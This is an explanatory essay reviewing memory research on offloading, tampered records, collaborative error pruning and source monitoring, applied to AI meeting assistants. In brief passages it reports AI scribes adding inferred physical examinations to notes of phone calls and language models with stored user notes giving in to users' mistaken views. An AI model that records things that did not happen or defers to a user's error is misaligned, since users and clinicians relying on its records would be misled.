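A user who opens a file and reads that the team agreed to launch in May has to decide whether to accept it. Arango-Muñoz (2013), in *Scaffolded Memory and Metacognitive Feelings*, calls this the endorsement problem. It differs from the selection problem, which is whether to look something up or try to remember it. People also face the endorsement problem with their own memories, as when someone recalls that Sydney is the capital of Australia but decides not to believe it. Arango-Muñoz argues that metamemory produces feelings of confidence or doubt, which guide the decision.

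*Metacognition and Endorsement* (Michaelian, 2012) describes two stages in forming a belief from a record. A source supplies information, and a filter accepts or rejects it. If the source is almost always right, the filter can accept everything and the person will still form mostly true beliefs. Accepting everything is sensible with a text file, which rarely changes on its own.

Risko, Kelly and colleagues (2019), in *Offloading memory leaves us vulnerable to memory manipulation*, gave three reasons to expect that people would miss a change to such a file:

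- People take in less of what they expect to look up.
- They have a ready excuse when an entry feels unfamiliar, because they left the remembering to the file.
- They trust the file, which has always returned what they put in it.

### One extra word

In the first experiment by Risko and colleagues, 72 students heard four lists of about 20 unrelated words and typed each word into a file. After each list, the screen went dark and they counted backwards by sevens for 30 seconds. They then got the file back, wrote down the words they had heard, and rated how confident they were that each had been on the list. In the fourth round only, while the students were counting, a researcher added a word to the top or middle of the file.

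All 72 students wrote the added word down, but 19 rated their confidence in it at 0%, including 17 of the 36 who had found it at the top of the list. Those 19 may have thought that their job was to copy the file, or that the word must have been on the list even though they didn't remember it. Either way, they lost nothing by copying it, so the confidence ratings are more informative than what the students wrote down. Confidence averaged 79% when the added word was in the middle and 46% when it came first, compared with 89% for the real words.

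The researchers then asked more and more direct questions. When they asked whether anything had stood out in the final list, 86% of students with a word added in the middle gave no sign of having noticed it, as did 56% of those with a word added at the top. Finally, the researchers said they might have added a word and asked the students to find it. Only 28% picked it out when it was in the middle, compared with 53% when it came first. Guessing would have succeeded about 5% of the time, so the students had some sense of what didn't belong. But most of those with a word added in the middle picked a word they had really heard in the previous few minutes.

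The advantage of the first position may be partly due to students doubting first words in general. They were also less confident about the first word when it was real (70%).

Copying was not an issue in the third experiment, in which 120 students judged the words one at a time with the file in view. They said 78% of the time that the added word had been on the list, compared with 98% for words that really had been, and most said it had "definitely" been there. This time its position made little difference. Only 18% could later pick it out when it was in the middle and 27% when it was at the top.

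### After the file is gone

In their second and third experiments, Risko and colleagues also gave students a surprise test without the file. The second experiment had 40 students and always put the added word in the middle. After another 30 seconds of counting, students saw a mixture of words and judged whether they had heard each one in the final list. These are the shares they accepted:

| Type of word | Second experiment | Third experiment |
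|---|---|---|
| Really in the final list | 66% | 70% |
| Added to the file | 60% | 48% |
| In the third list | 40% | 35% |
| In the first list | 16% | 18% |
| Never presented | 2.5% | 4% |

In the second experiment, students accepted the added word almost as often as the real ones. In the third, they could tell the difference but still accepted the added word about half the time. Of those who had accepted it with the file in view, 54% accepted it again afterwards, compared with 26% of those who had not.

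Signal detection theory offers a way to measure how well people told the words apart. It assumes that each word produces some feeling of familiarity, stronger on average for real words than for false ones, and that people say yes whenever the feeling passes a threshold. Someone with a low threshold will accept more words of every kind, which says little about their ability to tell them apart. To separate the two, researchers compare the hit rate (the share of real words accepted) with the false-alarm rate (the share of false words accepted):

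d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 2.5% becomes −1.96. A d' of 0 means people cannot tell the two kinds of word apart.

In the second experiment, d', which measures how well students told studied words from new ones, was z(0.66) − z(0.025) = 0.41 + 1.96, or about 2.4, for words they had never encountered. For the added word, it was z(0.66) − z(0.60) = 0.41 − 0.25, or about 0.2. Students easily rejected ordinary new words but could barely distinguish the added word, which had appeared in their own file, from words they had studied.

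This calculation is only an illustration, because each student saw a single added word and pooling everyone's answers gives just 40. The 95% confidence interval for the 60% figure runs from 43% to 73%, and that uncertainty alone would allow a d' anywhere between about −0.2 and 0.6. The third experiment gives a d' of about 0.6.

The comparison with new words also makes the mistake seem stranger than it was. Students had seen the added word in the file a minute or two earlier, and those in the second experiment had written it out. Words from the third list are a fairer comparison, because students had also encountered those recently but in the wrong place. They accepted 40% of them, for a d' of about 0.7. The difference between these words and the added word was no longer significant once Risko and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. Some of the apparent false memories were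 therefore probably ordinary confusion about where a word had come from. Such confusion could still harm a user who read about the May launch in a summary and later remembered it from the meeting.

### What a warning does

In *On our susceptibility to external memory store manipulation* (2021), Pereira, Kelly and colleagues from the same laboratory tested whether people become more careful once they know that someone has changed their file. The procedure was similar, but with a fifth round. After the fourth round, the researchers told participants which word had been added to their file and asked whether they had noticed it. The researchers then added another word in the fifth round.

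The first experiment had 32 students, who judged each word with the file in view. The second had 160 people online, who typed out only the words they thought they had studied. Half of the online group received no notice about the first addition. For comparison, the researchers tracked a genuine word that came just before the added one:

| Group | Accepted the added word, fourth round | Accepted the added word, fifth round | Accepted the genuine word, fourth round | Accepted the genuine word, fifth round |
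|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, with notice | 94% | 72% | 100% | 100% |
| Second experiment, with notice | 78% | 41% | 93% | 90% |
| Second experiment, without notice | 65% | 58% | 94% | 88% |

The notice clearly helped, but how much is uncertain. In the second experiment, acceptance fell by 37 percentage points with the notice and by 7 without it, a difference of 30 points. However, acceptance in the notice group was already 13 points higher before the researchers treated the groups differently. In the fifth round alone, it was 17 points lower than in the other group.

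People seem to have become better at telling added words from genuine ones, rather than just stricter about every word. The evidence is a rough check using signal detection. In the second experiment, acceptance of added words fell from 78% to 41%, which corresponds to raising the threshold for accepting a word by one standard deviation. On the simplest version of the model, the same change would have cut acceptance of the genuine word from 93% to about 68%, but it fell only to 90%. People may have studied the fifth list more carefully once they knew the file could change, although they did not report relying on the file any less than the other group did. Pereira and colleagues leave open another possibility, that most genuine words felt so familiar that people accepted them even with a stricter threshold.

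Suspecting an error is also easier than finding it. In the first experiment, 66% of students thought that the researchers had added a word in the fifth round, but only 34% could pick it out. This was despite an unusually good warning, which was about a specific error, came immediately afterwards, and concerned a task that people were about to repeat.

A third experiment, with another 160 people, tested the effect of expecting to have the file. After three ordinary rounds, the researchers told half the participants that they would have to recall the next list without their file. Everyone then got the file anyway, with a word added. Those who had not expected the file wrote down the added word 44% of the time, compared with 66% for the others, and were better at picking it out afterwards (75% compared with 54%).

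The likely explanation is that they studied harder and so remembered more to check the file against. The unexpected return of the file may also have made them suspicious. If studying harder was the reason, people can best check an assistant's notes when they have paid attention as though there would be no notes. That gives up much of the convenience of having an assistant take them.

Some people also caught the added word by being generally cautious. In the second experiment, those who left it out in the fourth round had written down 80% of the genuine words in the first three rounds, compared with 93% for everyone else. The third experiment showed a similar gap. A user who doubts everything in a meeting summary might reject the false agreement about May but also ignore Owen's real promise to get a quote.

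### Checking a good record and a bad one

How much this matters depends on how often the record is wrong. Michaelian adapts a formula from research on how people detect lies, which gives the share of accepted information that is true. If p is the share of entries that are true, a the chance that a person accepts a true entry, and b the chance that they accept a false one, then:

share of accepted entries that are true = ap / (ap + b(1 − p))

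Suppose a user checks a record about as well as the group that received the notice in the second experiment by Pereira and colleagues. Before the notice, a was 0.93 and b was 0.78. After it, a was 0.90 and b was 0.41.

| Entries that are wrong | Wrong among those accepted, before notice | Wrong among those accepted, after notice |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.2% | 2.3% |
| 30% | 26.4% | 16.3% |

Before the warning, checking the record is hardly better than accepting everything in it. The warning helps readers remove a fair number of errors, but an unchecked record with 5% of its entries wrong is still much more reliable than one with 30% wrong that a warned reader has checked. For users who check this poorly, a more accurate assistant would help more than a better warning. The calculation covers only false entries, not omissions.

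### When an assistant wrote the record

The added word in the Waterloo experiments was fairly easy to catch in some respects. People had typed the rest of the list themselves, usually about a minute earlier, and the added word had no special connection to the words around it. Risko and colleagues expect that people would also accept a word that suited its list, such as "sleep" in a list about sleep, and that they would miss the added word more often after longer delays. An assistant's errors tend to be plausible, and a user may not read them for weeks.

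The students had also typed their lists themselves, so a word they didn't remember typing could look out of place. When an assistant paraphrases, none of the wording is the user's, so the user can't use unfamiliar phrasing to judge whether the content is right.

People can miss altered details as well as added ones. Risko and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Cochran and colleagues in which participants watched a crime and reported what they had seen, for example by choosing the culprit from a line-up. The researchers later showed them altered versions of their own reports, and the changes influenced what participants reported afterwards.

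Assistants also infer things. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded or scripted medical consultations through three commercial AI scribes and found at least one confirmed failure in 31.3% of the 565 notes. Two of the scribes included physical examinations in their notes of telephone calls. In one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't, yet the note had a physical examination section describing the patient's rash. A clinician who read the note a month later would have little reason to doubt it, since they usually examine rashes.

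An inference is also harder to classify than an extra word, because a word was either on the list or not. One person might consider "the team favoured May" a fair reading of a meeting, while another might call it an error. When Fox and colleagues gave the same AI reviewer a lenient instruction instead of a strict one, the share of suspected errors it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Rates like those from Waterloo would therefore depend heavily on what researchers counted as an error.

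These experiments apply even less to omissions, because nobody deleted a word from a participant's file. A user may notice an added word because it feels unfamiliar, but can notice a missing one only by remembering it unprompted. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found a similar asymmetry in AI reviewers of medical notes. When comparing a faulty note with a correct version, one reviewer scored 0.89 out of 1 on errors present in the note. On omissions it scored 0.56, where 0.5 is chance, even when explicitly instructed to report them.

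The AI was better at spotting omissions when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The best method still flagged only 37% of notes with an omission, and it wrongly flagged 6% of complete ones. Human readers may miss omissions for different reasons, but the same approach should work for them. A user who has already written down "Owen, quote" can check whether the summary includes it.

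### People checking AI text

Experiments with doctors come closer to ordinary use, although they test checking more than memory. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care physicians handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The medical reference service epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the physicians did not deal with the errors adequately. That failure rate is similar to the one for words added in the middle of a list, even though the physicians were reading text in their own field.

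Results from real messages are somewhat more encouraging. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an AI system to count errors in 1,570 drafts and found 0.27 per draft in those clinicians used and 0.69 in those they discarded. Incomplete answers to the patient's question were 8 percentage points less common in the used drafts. Clinicians can check for this kind of omission by comparing the draft with the patient's message. Failures to refer a patient for more urgent care were 1.1 points more common in the used drafts. That is a difference of only one or two messages among the 132 used drafts, so it is weak evidence that clinicians overlook subtler omissions.

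People sometimes know enough to spot an error but still miss it. In *Are We On Track?* (2025), 15 people tried AI tools that helped them keep sight of their goals during meetings. Six at first thought the AI-generated goals matched their own, and noticed discrepancies only when interviewers questioned them further. Better questions might therefore help people notice errors even if their memory doesn't improve. Arango-Muñoz cites research in which people judged their memory more accurately when asked whether they were forgetting something than when asked whether they remembered everything. An assistant could ask "What is missing or wrong here?" instead of "Does this look right?"

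People catch some errors without help. *An Open Book, On Whose Terms?* (2026) describes an older woman whose son received AI summaries of her week, drawn partly from motion sensors in her home. When one summary reported a Monday nap, she wrote to him, "I did NOT take a nap as I was at the doctor's," and added that she didn't have yoga on Mondays either. She had never relied on the summary to remember her own week, and a doctor's appointment is easier to recall than the absence of a nap. We can't tell from this example how many less obvious errors she missed.

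Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the US for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. They found that the public is well aware of AI mistakes and that many respondents report checking for them, for instance by comparing answers with other online sources. The survey did not measure whether respondents found any mistakes. Comparing answers with online sources works better for a tax rule than for a private meeting, because no website records what was said there. To check an AI's account of the meeting, the user would need a recording, notes from the time, or someone else who was there.

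## When does a second rememberer remove errors?

A colleague who was at the meeting can pass on a false detail or catch one. If Owen says that the team agreed to launch in May, Nadia may reply that she only suggested May. Psychologists use the term error pruning for the removal of false details when people recall together. It is the opposite of social contagion, and whether a group removes errors or spreads them depends largely on how its members talk to one another. These experiments all paired people with other people, so they can suggest what an assistant would need to prune errors, but not how well any assistant does it.

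### Groups that had to agree

In *Consensus collaboration enhances group and individual recall accuracy*, Harris, Barnier and Sutton (2012) had 135 students study 45 words and then write down, alone, as many as they could remember. After ten minutes of Sudoku, the students recalled the words again. A third did so in groups of three, with an experimenter asking each person in turn for a word. Another third, also in threes, wrote a joint list and had to leave out any word they didn't all remember seeing. The rest worked alone, and the researchers pooled their answers three at a time to make nominal groups. Ten minutes later, everyone recalled the words once more, alone.

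| How students recalled the second time | Correct words per group | False words per group | False share of the group's answers | False share of each person's answers later, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, then pooled | 33.9 | 2.0 | 5.5% | 7.1% |
| Taking turns | 29.5 | 1.8 | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Agreeing on each word | 26.4 | 0.4 | 1.5% | 3.7% |

The word counts are calculated from the percentages that Harris and colleagues report. Taking turns made the groups list fewer correct words and did not improve their accuracy. The groups that had to agree made about a quarter as many errors as the others. They also listed the fewest correct words, though not significantly fewer than the groups that took turns.

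Some of the accuracy lasted when students recalled the words alone at the end. Former members of the agreeing groups made clearly fewer errors than those who had taken turns. Their advantage over students who had always worked alone was about as large but narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons. False words had made up about 4% of everyone's answers on their first lists. That share grew for the other students but stayed the same for those who had to agree, so the discussion seems to have prevented new errors more than it removed old ones.

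The same researchers found a similar pattern in *Shared Encoding and the Costs and Benefits of Collaborative Recall* (Harris, Barnier and Sutton, 2012), which tested 129 students on 30 words for personality traits. False words made up 0.7% of the answers from groups that had to agree and 11.8% of those from nominal groups. When the students later recalled the words alone, the figures were 4.2% and 7.3%.

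That experiment also suggests that groups can gain accuracy without losing much completeness. Groups that had studied the words together, agreeing on a celebrity to match each trait, later recalled 81% of the words, almost as many as comparable nominal groups (83%). Groups whose members had studied separately recalled only 69%, compared with 88% for nominal groups. Colleagues who sat through the same meeting may therefore be able to check one another's memories without losing many correct details, especially if they talked about those details at the time.

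### What discussion adds

Other studies also find that people need a chance to discuss what they remember. *How collaboration reduces memory errors* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) combined 64 samples totaling 6,225 people. Collaborating groups made fewer errors than nominal groups by 0.74 standard deviations, a fairly large effect. The difference was 0.90 when groups had to agree and 0.77 when they could talk freely, but only 0.07 when members took turns, too small to distinguish from zero.

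People who take turns may be too busy to check. When Harris and colleagues asked students what they had been doing while others recalled words, 78% of those taking turns said they were thinking of what to say next, and 13% said they were checking whether the other person was right. In the groups that had to agree, 42% said they were checking. That is little more than one person in each group of three, but it was apparently enough to catch errors.

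Saraiva and Garrido (2024), in *Misinformation in social interaction*, tested whether discussion also protects people from false suggestions. They showed 312 people a silent three-minute video of a bank robbery and then gave them 32 statements to mark as true or false. Half were false, such as that the thief wore sports shoes, when he had worn boots. Some people answered alone, and others answered in pairs, either taking turns without comment or discussing each statement until they agreed.

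Pairs who discussed the statements accepted an average of 5.8 of the 16 false ones, compared with 6.9 for people working alone and 7.3 for pairs who took turns. When everyone later described the video alone, those who had discussed the statements repeated fewer of the false details than those who had taken turns, but not significantly fewer than those who had answered alone.

Taking turns also let errors spread. Later, people in those pairs were about as likely to recall a false detail that their partner had accepted (23%) as one they had accepted themselves (22%). They had heard and written down each of their partner's answers but had no opportunity to question them. Reading an assistant's summary from top to bottom is rather similar.

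### Two heads compared with one

Nominal groups are a fair comparison for how much people recall together, but they overstate how much error pruning would help someone deciding whether to consult a partner, because pooling two people's answers also pools their mistakes. Saraiva and Garrido paired up people who had worked alone and counted a false statement as accepted if either person had accepted it. These nominal pairs accepted 10.6 false statements. Pairs who discussed their answers accepted 45% fewer than that, but only 16% fewer than one person working alone.

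The same issue affects the eyewitness experiments in *Long-lasting positive effects of collaborative remembering on false assents to misleading questions*, by Rossi-Arnaud, Spataro and colleagues. Pairs of students watched 11 minutes of the film *Dog Day Afternoon* and then had to answer questions about things that had not happened. For example, they had to say which part of a robber's clothing caught fire, although none of it did. Later the researchers asked the students whether they had seen such events. After an hour, pairs answering together said yes to 38% of the false events they had already answered questions about, compared with 66% for nominal pairs. After a week, with different students, the figures were 61% and 79%.

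Rossi-Arnaud and colleagues give no figures for single witnesses, but we can estimate them roughly. If two people each accept a share p of the false events, independently of each other, the share accepted by at least one of them is 1 − (1 − p)². This equals 79% when p is about 54%, which would make one witness at least as accurate as a pair after a week. If partners tended to accept the same false events, which seems likely because the events were so plausible, p would be higher and the pair would look better. The benefit over a single witness could therefore be substantial or absent. The pairs also answered the final questions together, so the experiments show that joint checking can still help after a week, compared with pooling separate answers, but not that it changed what either person remembered alone.

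The groups that had to agree on each word passed this harder test. False words made up 1.5% of their answers, less than half the share in the first lists students wrote alone.

### Checking or holding back

Groups might also make fewer errors because members who are unsure keep quiet to avoid being wrong in front of others. Such a group would list fewer false details without anyone correcting anything, but it would also list fewer true ones.

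Harris and colleagues had recorded the groups, so they could test this by counting every word that anyone in the agreeing groups mentioned, including those the group rejected. Of these words, 4.2% were false, not significantly different from the 5.5% in nominal groups. Members had therefore suggested false words at roughly the usual rate, and the discussion had removed most of them. But with only 15 groups of each kind, the researchers could easily have missed members holding back some words. If we take the averages at face value, about a third of the improvement came before the discussion and two-thirds during it.

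The discussion also removed correct words. The reported percentages work out to about 1.3 false words mentioned and 0.4 kept in an average group, compared with 29.1 correct words mentioned and 26.4 kept. The group therefore rejected about three correct words for every false one. This is still much better than rejecting words at random, since groups rejected about two-thirds of the false words and only 9% of the correct ones. But someone who applied the same rule to meeting notes could lose several real decisions for every false one they removed.

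Requiring everyone to remember a word may itself have removed many of the false words. A false word often occurs to just one person, whereas several people may remember a real one, so the rule would remove most false words even if nobody could tell which they were.

The experiment with the robbery video offers better evidence that discussion improves judgement. Pairs who discussed the statements accepted fewer false ones than people working alone, and slightly more true ones (13.1 out of 16, compared with 12.6), though the difference for true statements was not significant. If discussion had only made people more cautious, they should have accepted fewer true statements as well.

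### Corrections that did not last

In another study, error pruning disappeared as soon as people were on their own. Wei, Charbonneau and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the time course of post collaborative benefits*, tested 252 students with short passages and lists of words. Each list contained items from one category, such as kitchen utensils, but left out the five most typical. Pairs who recalled the lists together, talking however they liked, wrote down 15% of the missing words, compared with 35% for nominal pairs. They also added about half as many false statements to the passages as nominal pairs did.

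The students then recalled everything alone after five minutes, two days or a week. Those who had worked in pairs wrote down 17% of the missing words after five minutes and 27% after a week, compared with 23% and 24% for those who had always worked alone. There was no significant difference overall or for the passages. But former partners still recalled slightly more correct details after a week.

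Wei and colleagues suggest several reasons. People may remember that someone said a word but forget that their partner rejected it. They may go along with a correction without believing it. Or they may hold back words they are unsure of in company and write them down later when alone, in which case there was never a correction to remember.

The comparison with nominal pairs may also explain part of it. If partners made their mistakes independently, a nominal pair's 35% corresponds to about 19% for each person. The real pairs' 15% would then be only a small improvement on one person's memory, leaving little benefit to carry over to the later test.

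Other studies are also inconsistent. Saraiva and Garrido describe one from 2013 in which people who had answered questions with a partner reported more false details a week later than people who had always answered alone. The lasting benefit that Harris, Barnier and Sutton found may have depended on their procedure, in which students had to explicitly accept or reject each word and took the final test only ten minutes later.

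The kind of error probably matters too. *A meta-analytic investigation into the factors moderating the number of errors* (2023), an honours thesis from the University of Adelaide, combined 99 results and separated spontaneous mistakes from those that experimenters had tried to cause. Groups made far fewer spontaneous errors than nominal groups (0.80 standard deviations), but the difference for induced errors was small and not significant (0.26). If a list of related words makes everyone think of "sleep", for example, there may be nobody to correct the mistake. The thesis excluded recognition tests, which may be why its result looks less favourable than those of the robbery experiments.

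These results give people who use an assistant a reason to correct errors in its stored notes as well as in the conversation. A user who tells the assistant that nobody agreed on May could still falsely remember an agreement a week later, but the corrected notes would have the right version.

### What an assistant would need

Even people correct each other's memories only when several things go right. Rossi-Arnaud and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment in which people studied words in threes and later judged whether they had seen particular combinations. A group could correct a member's mistake if its members disagreed, one of them recalled the right combination, and that memory persuaded the rest. The first two conditions were both met in only 27 of 400 trials with rearranged words. Similarly, a user and an assistant would each need independent evidence, and they would need to discuss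 each detail and be able to disagree with each other.

An assistant that has only the user's notes can find contradictions within them, but it has no independent evidence and will repeat a mistaken note such as "May launch agreed". A recording provides that evidence, but only if the assistant goes back to it. If the assistant consults only a summary it made earlier, it will repeat any errors in that summary. A second assistant working from the same faulty transcript as the first would probably repeat the same errors.

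The user also needs evidence independent of the assistant's meeting summary, either from memory or from notes made before reading it. If someone knows about the meeting only from the summary, their agreement doesn't show that the summary is accurate. Even a user who attended may make the same mistake as the assistant if the mistake is plausible.

Most summaries are a block of text, which gives the reader no particular reason to stop at any one sentence. An assistant could instead discuss the important claims one at a time, asking what the user remembers before showing its own answer.

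However, an assistant should not copy the rule that a detail is kept only if everyone remembers it. People use assistants largely to keep what they expect to forget. If a user remembers a fifth of a meeting, deleting everything they can't confirm would remove about four-fifths of an accurate record. The assistant could keep those details and mark them as unconfirmed.

Checking a hundred details this way would also be so tedious that most users would start agreeing to everything. A few questions about decisions, names and dates would probably catch the most important errors.

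A partner who gives in too easily removes few errors, and language models with stored notes about a user sometimes adopt that user's mistaken views. If Owen wrongly insists that he never promised to get a quote, an assistant that apologises and deletes the promise makes the record worse. An assistant that insists on its own version without evidence is no better when Owen is right.

When human partners disagree about a memory, they often have only their confidence to persuade each other with. Harris and colleagues point out that giving in improves accuracy when the other person is right, and that contagion experiments rule out this benefit by using a confederate who introduces errors on purpose. An assistant could settle the matter by playing a recording of Owen making the promise, but if it has no recording, it should say that it can't tell who is right.

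An assistant that has the recording, asks what the user remembers before giving its own account, and shows its evidence could therefore be better than most colleagues at checking the user's memory. An ordinary chat based on the user's own notes is a much weaker check. The user may still catch the assistant's errors, but how many depends heavily on what they remember.

### How many errors survive

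Suppose an assistant's record of several meetings contains 100 details, five of them wrong. A user can catch an error only if they have an independent memory of that detail and also notice that it conflicts with the record. The number of errors left is then:

errors left = assistant's errors × (1 − share the user remembers × share of conflicts they spot)

Suppose the user remembers 70% of the details and spots 80% of the conflicts. They catch 56% of the errors, or 2.8 of the five, and 2.2 survive. Now suppose they leave the remembering to the assistant and retain only 20% of the details:

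| Assistant's errors | Details the user remembers | Conflicts the user spots | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70% | 80% | 2.2 |
| 5 | 20% | 80% | 4.2 |
| 5 | 20% | 100% | 4.0 |
| 2.5 | 20% | 80% | 2.1 |

The assistant is equally accurate in the first two rows, but almost twice as many errors remain in the second. Paying closer attention hardly helps, because the user remembers only a fifth of the details and can't check the rest, even if they notice every conflict. The assistant would have to make half as many errors to bring the total back to about the first row's level.

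These figures are invented, and the fall from 70% to 20% is steeper than anything in the offloading experiments. In the Waterloo study with handwritten lists, recall fell from 54% to 30%. If the user's memory falls from and to those levels, and they still spot 80% of conflicts, surviving errors rise from 2.8 to 3.8. The assistant would then need to cut its errors by about a quarter to compensate.

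The real effect could also be larger. The formula assumes that users are as likely to remember the details an assistant gets wrong as any others. But an assistant will probably make more mistakes about things people said only once or in passing, and users tend to forget those too. If the user remembers 20% of the details overall but only 10% of those the assistant got wrong, 4.6 of the five errors remain.

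Users can also introduce errors. Suppose the user with the better memory misremembers 3% of the details they think they know and changes the record to match. They have a memory of about 67 of the 95 correct details, so this adds two new errors and brings the total from 2.2 to 4.2. A user who remembered little but changed no correct details would do at least as well. Checking each conflict against a recording would avoid the problem, because the user's memory would only be used to decide which details to check.

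## Do people know what came from the assistant and what came from themselves?

A user's memory is an independent check on an assistant's record only if it didn't come from that record, so users need to know where their memories came from. After working with AI, people are often bad at telling which memories came from the AI and which from themselves, at least when a week has passed and they had no reason to keep track.

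### How people work out where a memory came from

Psychologists use the term "source monitoring" for judging where a memory or idea came from. Memories aren't labelled with their source, so people infer it from what the memory is like. *Monitoring what is real* gives the example of someone who can recall how a news story sounded but not how it looked, and who may conclude that they heard it on the radio. According to *The role of executive function in children's source monitoring*, memories of one's own thoughts tend to include traces of mental effort, such as working through a plan, while memories of outside events tend to include more sights and sounds. People also guess from plausibility. *Source memory for advertisements* points out that they may decide they read a claim in a left-wing newspaper because it fits the newspaper's politics.

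When Nadia makes a remark across a table, details such as her voice and where she was sitting can later help people remember that it came from her. A chat leaves fewer clues like these, because every answer appears in the same window, often in words close to the user's own. The text is also easy to read, and *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that people can mistake this ease for a sign that they produced something themselves.

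People had trouble telling their own contributions from others' before AI assistants existed. In a 1997 experiment that Zindulka and colleagues describe, people alternated between solving word puzzles and copying out an experimenter's sentences, and later misattributed a large share of the material.

Someone who attended the meeting may be able to check their memory of an agreement by recalling who proposed it and how the others reacted. If they remember "May" but none of those details, they have some reason to doubt the memory. But real memories also lose such details within weeks, and in the contagion experiments people said they "just knew" that some objects had been there when they had not.

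### A week after working with a chatbot

Zindulka and colleagues tested source monitoring directly, with a method and predictions registered in advance. They gave 184 people eight practical problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans. For each problem, participants entered five ideas of one to three words, then expanded each idea into a sentence. They produced half of the ideas and half of the sentences on their own, and the rest with a chatbot running on GPT-4.1-mini. When participants entered ideas with the chatbot, they could paste and delete its text but not type their own.

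About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 they had never seen. The short ideas did not appear again. Participants judged whether they remembered working on each sentence and, if so, whether the idea and the wording were their own or came with AI support. Fewer than one in ten had guessed that the session would test their memory. The researchers' statistical model gives these estimates of how often people were right:

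| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| Chatbot | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% | 89.2% |

When people had written their own sentence about one of the chatbot's ideas, they were worse than a coin toss at identifying where the idea came from, claiming 62% of those ideas as their own. Zindulka and colleagues suggest that a bare idea has little sensory detail to mark it as someone else's, and that developing it can make it feel like one's own.

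People also seem to have judged whose idea it was partly by who had written the sentence attached to it. When they had written the sentence, they claimed 92% of their own ideas and 62% of the chatbot's. When the chatbot had written it, they claimed 64% of their own ideas and 21% of the chatbot's. On average, who wrote the sentence changed the share of ideas they claimed by 35 percentage points, almost as much as who had the idea (37 points).

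Someone who assumes that whoever wrote a sentence also came up with the idea will be right when one source did both and wrong when the person did one and the AI did the other. This assumption could explain much of people's difficulty identifying sources in mixed workflows, even if mixing does not especially harm memory. Zindulka and colleagues recommend keeping the AI's role consistent, but this may do more to make people's guesses correct than to help them remember.

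### Separating memory from guessing

Zindulka and colleagues also fitted a multinomial processing tree, a model that treats each answer as the result of several steps, each with its own probability. When someone sees a sentence they worked on, the steps are:

1. They recognise it with probability d.
2. If they recognise it, they remember the source with probability s.
3. If they recognise it but don't remember the source, they guess "AI" with probability β.

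The chance that someone recognises one of the chatbot's ideas and attributes it correctly is therefore:

d × [s + (1 − s) × β]

For ideas, the estimates were d = 0.86, s = 0.39 and β = 0.43. These give a 56% chance of a correct answer, with about 34 percentage points coming from remembering the source and the rest from lucky guesses. For sentences, s was higher, at 0.62. When people guessed, they tended to claim ideas as their own and credit sentences to the AI.

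Sentences may have been easier to attribute because participants could see them. When asked at the end about their strategies, 58% of participants mentioned style, such as tone or British spelling. Zindulka and colleagues doubt that style explains the result, because studies have found that people usually do little better than chance at telling AI text from human text. But those studies mostly concern other people's writing, and people probably recognise their own more easily.

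The model uses the same source-memory parameter, s, for people's own ideas and the chatbot's, so it shows that source memory was weak overall, but not that AI weakened it. The researchers fitted separate models for ideas and sentences because a joint model could not reproduce how closely people's answers about the two were related. Using one answer to work out the other would produce such a close link.

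People were better at recognising solutions than at remembering their source. They recognised about 98% of the solutions they had produced entirely alone and 88% of those they had produced entirely with the chatbot. But they also claimed to remember 27% of the sentences they had never seen. This rose to 39% for sentences about problems they had worked on, even though the researchers had deliberately made these sentences distinctive, such as one about cleaning the oceans with genetically modified kelp.

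When people had written up a chatbot's idea themselves, they were no more confident about its source when they were right than when they were wrong. Their confidence averaged 80 out of 100, compared with 85 for ideas they had both come up with and written up themselves.

This experiment tested memory for ideas rather than events, and participants had little reason to care who had thought of each idea. The closest match in the meeting example is a user who reads about the May launch in a summary and then emails a colleague about it in their own words. A week later, they may remember writing the email and take that as a sign that they knew about the launch before reading the summary.

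### People may not notice the source at all

People can't remember a source they never took in. In *Who—or What—Told You?*, Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026) asked 101 German speakers to imagine preparing for a pub quiz. Participants read 84 trivia statements in simplified screenshots of six websites, three with AI-written content, like ChatGPT, and three with human-written content, like Wikipedia. In a surprise test, they then saw these statements mixed with 42 new ones and had to say which site each had come from.

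In the test, someone who has forgotten that a fact came from ChatGPT, but remembers that an AI wrote it, should mistakenly choose another AI site such as Gemini rather than Wikipedia. From these mistakes, Metzger and colleagues estimated how often people remembered the kind of source after forgetting the site. The probability was 0.00 for AI sites and 0.12 for human ones. People remembered the statements themselves much better, with a recognition estimate of 0.79.

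This doesn't show that people ignore AI authorship in particular. Participants remembered the exact site no more than about 5% of the time, so they may have paid little attention to any of the sources. The sites were also described only beforehand, with no explicit AI label, and Metzger and colleagues plan to test more noticeable sources. Still, a user reading a meeting summary is also more interested in the content than in who wrote it.

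### Mistaking access for knowledge

People can also misjudge how much they know in general. *Searching for Explanations* (Fisher, Goddu and Keil, 2015) reported nine experiments in which searching the internet led people to think they knew more themselves. In the basic design, described in PsyPost's *Searching the internet inflates estimates of internal knowledge*, some people searched online for answers to questions such as how zippers work, while others weren't allowed to search. The searchers then rated themselves as better able to answer unrelated questions. The effect shrank or disappeared for questions about people's own lives, which Google can't answer. An assistant that stores records of a user's meetings can answer some of those questions, so this limit may not apply to it.

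*People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own* (Ward, 2021) found this effect in eight experiments with 1,917 people. In one of them, described in *People attribute information they found online to their own memory* (Sanchez, 2022), people who had used Google for a quiz expected to do better on another quiz without it, but they did no better than people who had not used it.

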